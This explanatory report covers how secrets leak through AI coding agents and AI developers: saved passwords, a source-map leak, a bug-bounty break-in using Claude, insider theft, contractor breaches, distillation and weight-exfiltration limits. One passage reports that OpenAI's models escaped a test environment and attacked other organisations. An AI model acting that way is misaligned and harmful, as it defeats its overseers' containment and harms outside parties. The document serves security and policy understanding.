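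Approving a command in Claude Code can leak a password, because choosing "don't ask again" saves the command in a settings file along with any password it contains. Developers clicked this option to avoid repeated questions, and each click added to the list of saved commands. The tool could instead save a description of the command with the password removed.

**Scanning** works much better on the settings files than on the screenshots. As with prompts, software is best at spotting keys, and it can search for them before anyone publishes the code. *New tools for open source maintainers* notes that GitHub now runs its secret scanner inside Copilot's security review, so developers and agents can catch secrets before they accept a change. But an ordinary password may look like any other word, and a review of the private repository doesn't cover a second repository that the agent creates.

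Most scanners read text and ignore pictures. Software that recognises text in images could find a password in a screenshot, but an unreleased feature has no standard form to search for. A model that can interpret images might recognise an internal dashboard, but it would also flag many harmless pages. Confidential information can also leak if the agent copies the words out of a picture and sends them as text. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 500 images, including chats, forms and dashboards.

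**Checking personal accounts** would have found most of the screenshots, but only after the agents had published them. Heaton advises companies to list everyone who has worked on their private repositories, including former staff, and search those people's public GitHub accounts. They should check gists and releases (packaged versions of a project) as well as ordinary files, because an image attached to a release doesn't appear in the file list. Some engineers may resent the search even though it covers only public pages, so the sensor maker should explain it to them first. The company can't delete anything from an engineer's own account, so it has to ask the engineer to do it, and it can't recall copies that other people have made.

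Companies should also read the skill files their agents share. At Glow's software company, someone could have stopped more than a dozen agents from repeating the mistake by reading one such file in July. Goldman Sachs's rule limiting coding agents to engineers wouldn't have helped, since every case Glow investigated began with a developer.

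## How AI developers guard their own models, code and training data

Companies that sell coding agents have confidential code of their own, and their staff and contractors can leak it in much the same ways that customers' engineers can leak theirs. Vendors' security also matters to customers, because an intruder who breaks into a vendor's systems to steal research might also find the sensor maker's stored prompts.

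### What a leak costs

Developers have the least recourse when model weights are stolen. Anyone with a full copy and enough suitable computers can run the model without paying for it, retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta had no way to recall them.

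A leaked launch plan loses its value much sooner. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) obtained a draft blog post in which Anthropic described an unreleased model that was larger, more capable and more expensive than its Opus models. Rivals got a few weeks' warning. By June, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5, and little in the draft was still secret.

| Material | What an outsider could do with it | When the harm fades |
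|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | When much better models are freely available |
| Training methods | Train a comparable model more cheaply | When other developers work them out |
| Training data | Train on it, or learn what the developer is trying to improve | Often not for years |
| Evaluation sets (questions that test a model) | Train a model to pass without making it more capable | When the developer writes new tests |
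| System prompts | Copy a product's behaviour or look for ways around its rules | At the next rewrite |
| Launch plans | Prepare a competing product | At launch |
| Customer contracts | Undercut the price | At renewal |

Training methods are easier to take from a developer than its models, code or training data. The weights of a large model fill several hard disks, but an engineer can remember a good method and describe it to a new employer in a few sentences.

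### Contractors

AI developers buy much of their training data from companies that hire people to write questions, grade answers and correct mistakes. The instructions for this work show what a developer thinks is wrong with its model, so these contractors learn a good deal about the developer's research without seeing its weights.

Scale AI kept many such instructions in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. In June 2025 Business Insider found thousands of pages in 85 documents about work for Google, Meta and xAI, including at least seven confidential Google manuals, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Strangers could also edit some of the files, so they could have changed the instructions and spoiled the resulting data. Five current and former contractors confirmed that the practice was widespread, TechBriefly (2025) reports. Scale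 switched off public sharing. It's hard to say how much business Scale lost because of the leak, since Google was reportedly already planning to leave after Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company that month.

Attackers stole data from Mercor, a $10 billion rival of Scale. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models, and used it to break into Mercor. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

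Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of WIRED's reporting. Contractors on Meta's projects couldn't log paid hours during the pause. Claw Times reports that OpenAI told WIRED the breach didn't affect its users' data, but that OpenAI was investigating whether the attackers had obtained its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic was investigating too.

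The attackers may have taken developers' training methods, but as of early April Mercor hadn't confirmed whether they had reached any customer's data. The breach did expose its workers' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and by late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The Next Web reports that more than 40,000 people were affected.

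### A publishing mistake at Anthropic

Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code itself, with no intruder or contractor involved. Companies that keep their source code private usually scramble it before they publish a program. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, released at the end of March 2026, included a source map, a file that can be used to turn the scrambled code back into the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

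The package exposed more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic removed it promptly, but that people had already made over 40,000 copies on GitHub. Engineers who studied the code found traces of unreleased features, including Kairos and autoDream.

Anthropic told VentureBeat that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and was due to "human error, not a security breach". Customers had reason to care about that, but a competitor could study the code either way. VentureBeat slightly overstated the code's value when it called it a "literal blueprint" for an AI agent. A rival could copy how Claude Code, the program on the engineer's laptop, manages files and tools, but would still need a model as good as Claude. A simple automatic check that rejects any release containing a source map would probably have caught the mistake.

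### Access to OpenAI's code repository

In mid-2026 three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI used Claude to get into OpenAI's main code repository. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. They broke into the server behind OpenAI's public user forum and found login tokens, some belonging to employees, that also worked on other OpenAI services.

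Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that a fix for the forum's flaw had existed for about a year, but the forum software's supplier hadn't adopted it. OpenAI released its own fix within 14 hours of the researchers' report. Deutscher dates the break-in to June, but 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's article, dates it to July.

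According to the Journal's sources, the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets" but no weights. The researchers stopped once they realised they might be reading sensitive files. OpenAI's review found only "limited" reading of code changes and information about its private repositories. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500, which is probably far less than a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would have paid for the same access.

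A thief wouldn't have reported the break-in, so OpenAI would have had to notice it in its logs. The thief could also have seen a great deal with one employee's login. OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository, so staff with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their jobs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. A shared repository does let engineers reuse and repair each other's code.

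### Departing staff

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and started another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

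According to the 2024 indictment, Ding avoided detection by copying text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. Data-loss prevention software that looked for the original files could easily have missed the PDFs. Blocking other companies' storage services wouldn't have helped, because Ding used Google's own.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood and each carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year and ordered him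 to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. The US State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

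xAI has had less success against the company it suspected of benefiting from a theft. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, for allegedly taking secrets about its chatbot Grok to a new job at OpenAI. Li had quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares. xAI alleges that he later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

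Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026, and also found that xAI hadn't shown that Li revealed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she ruled further attempts would be "futile". The ruling didn't clear Li. A lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden in February said that Li's answers in xAI's civil case could help prosecutors in a criminal one, but that xAI could use his silence against him.

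### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the answers of another (the teacher). The rival doesn't need to steal anything from the developer's computers to do this.

1. The rival writes a large number of questions or collects them from other sources.
2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an ordinary API account, and saves the answers.
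3. It trains its own model to give those answers.

In the third step, training minimises the sum, over every token in the teacher's answers, of

−ln *q*

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the total. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. The student never needs the teacher's weights, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent distillation. The developer sells the answers, and a rival can buy them like any other customer.

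Copying a model by training another on its outputs can be cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions in a similar way. Later that year Gudibande and colleagues found that such imitations copied the original model's style much better than its knowledge. Models seem to learn more from worked solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly step-by-step reasoning from its own R1 model, and one of them solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is common and legitimate, but the same method would work on a competitor's model if that model's reasoning were visible.

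In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily send, so a limit on each account would have caught few of them. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as many users asking for the same kind of reasoning. This is harder for a vendor that keeps no prompts.

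Developers forbid customers to use model outputs to build competing models, but a contract does little to stop someone who signs up under a false name. Developers also check customers' identities, limit how fast an account can send requests and share warning signs with other developers. Since September 2024, OpenAI has shown users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. This also prevents honest customers from using the full reasoning to check an answer.

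Distillation is difficult to prove. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, or it may have picked up the name from web pages that quote them.

### Controls on people, weights and outgoing data

OpenAI said in 2024 that several people must approve access to sensitive material such as model weights, and that this access expires after a set time. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun to divide staff into need-to-know groups, so that people on a secret project could discuss it only with others in their group. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

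The drawback of these groups is that researchers can't build on work they don't know about. The groups also don't prevent some kinds of spying. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. The Justice Department charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with planting it, and the case is still open.

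Limits on outgoing data protect weights especially well because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of weights. A thief with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the copy would take 200 days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to 50 days, and the thief might well be noticed before then. A cap on volume does almost nothing to protect training methods or source code, which take up much less space. At an average of 10 gigabytes a day, Ding's 2,000 pages would have taken less than a minute to copy, if each page had about 3,000 characters.

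Contractors need separate rules. OpenAI's security terms for suppliers would have required a company in Mercor's position to report the breach within 48 hours, but a quick report doesn't recover the data. A developer can limit the loss by having contractors work inside the developer's own systems, where it can turn off sharing and downloads, and by splitting a project so that no contractor sees all of it. But the developer then has to run those systems for thousands of temporary workers.

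### Security in safety frameworks

Some developers also include security in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. They do this because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards against helping with, for example, biological weapons.

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and a limit on outgoing data like the one described above. The standard was meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies. It didn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or sophisticated insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights.

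Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger protection as a model's capabilities grow. It uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which ranges from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the top level and that doing so would probably require government help.

In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on strengthening its infrastructure, and in November it announced a new round of internal security tests with an outside company, Cathedral Systems, according to Radar Digital.

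### Does secrecy hide safety problems?

Critics object that rules protecting secrets from rivals also hide safety problems from the public. This objection is strongest when only employees know about a danger. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security around model tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations. Independent researchers had also reported security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

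Developers can fairly argue that some secrecy makes people safer. Publishing a model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. A published evaluation set may end up in a later model's training data, and a good score on it would then mean little. A delay in announcing a break-in can also be justified. The public heard about Hacktron's access to the repository only in September, long after OpenAI's fix, but the researchers had found related flaws at other companies, which also needed time to repair them.

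This defence doesn't cover everything a developer may want to withhold. Outsiders don't need to see the weights to judge whether a company tested a model, what the tests found or whether executives ignored a warning. When confidential details are needed, a developer can show them to outside testers under an NDA. The testers' approval is worth less if the developer chose them and can stop them from publishing a bad result.

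Employees can fill some of the gap if the law protects them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect someone who gives the same information to a journalist, and many dangerous practices are legal, so reporting them may not be protected either.

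California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives extra protection to staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. They may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

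Many complaints fall short of that threshold. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety. He says he lost his job in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The new law wasn't in force at the time. Even today it might not help an engineer who warned that a chatbot was making sexual images of real people, because that harm, though serious, isn't catastrophic as the law defines it. The engineer would have to rely on California's general protections for employees who report illegal conduct.
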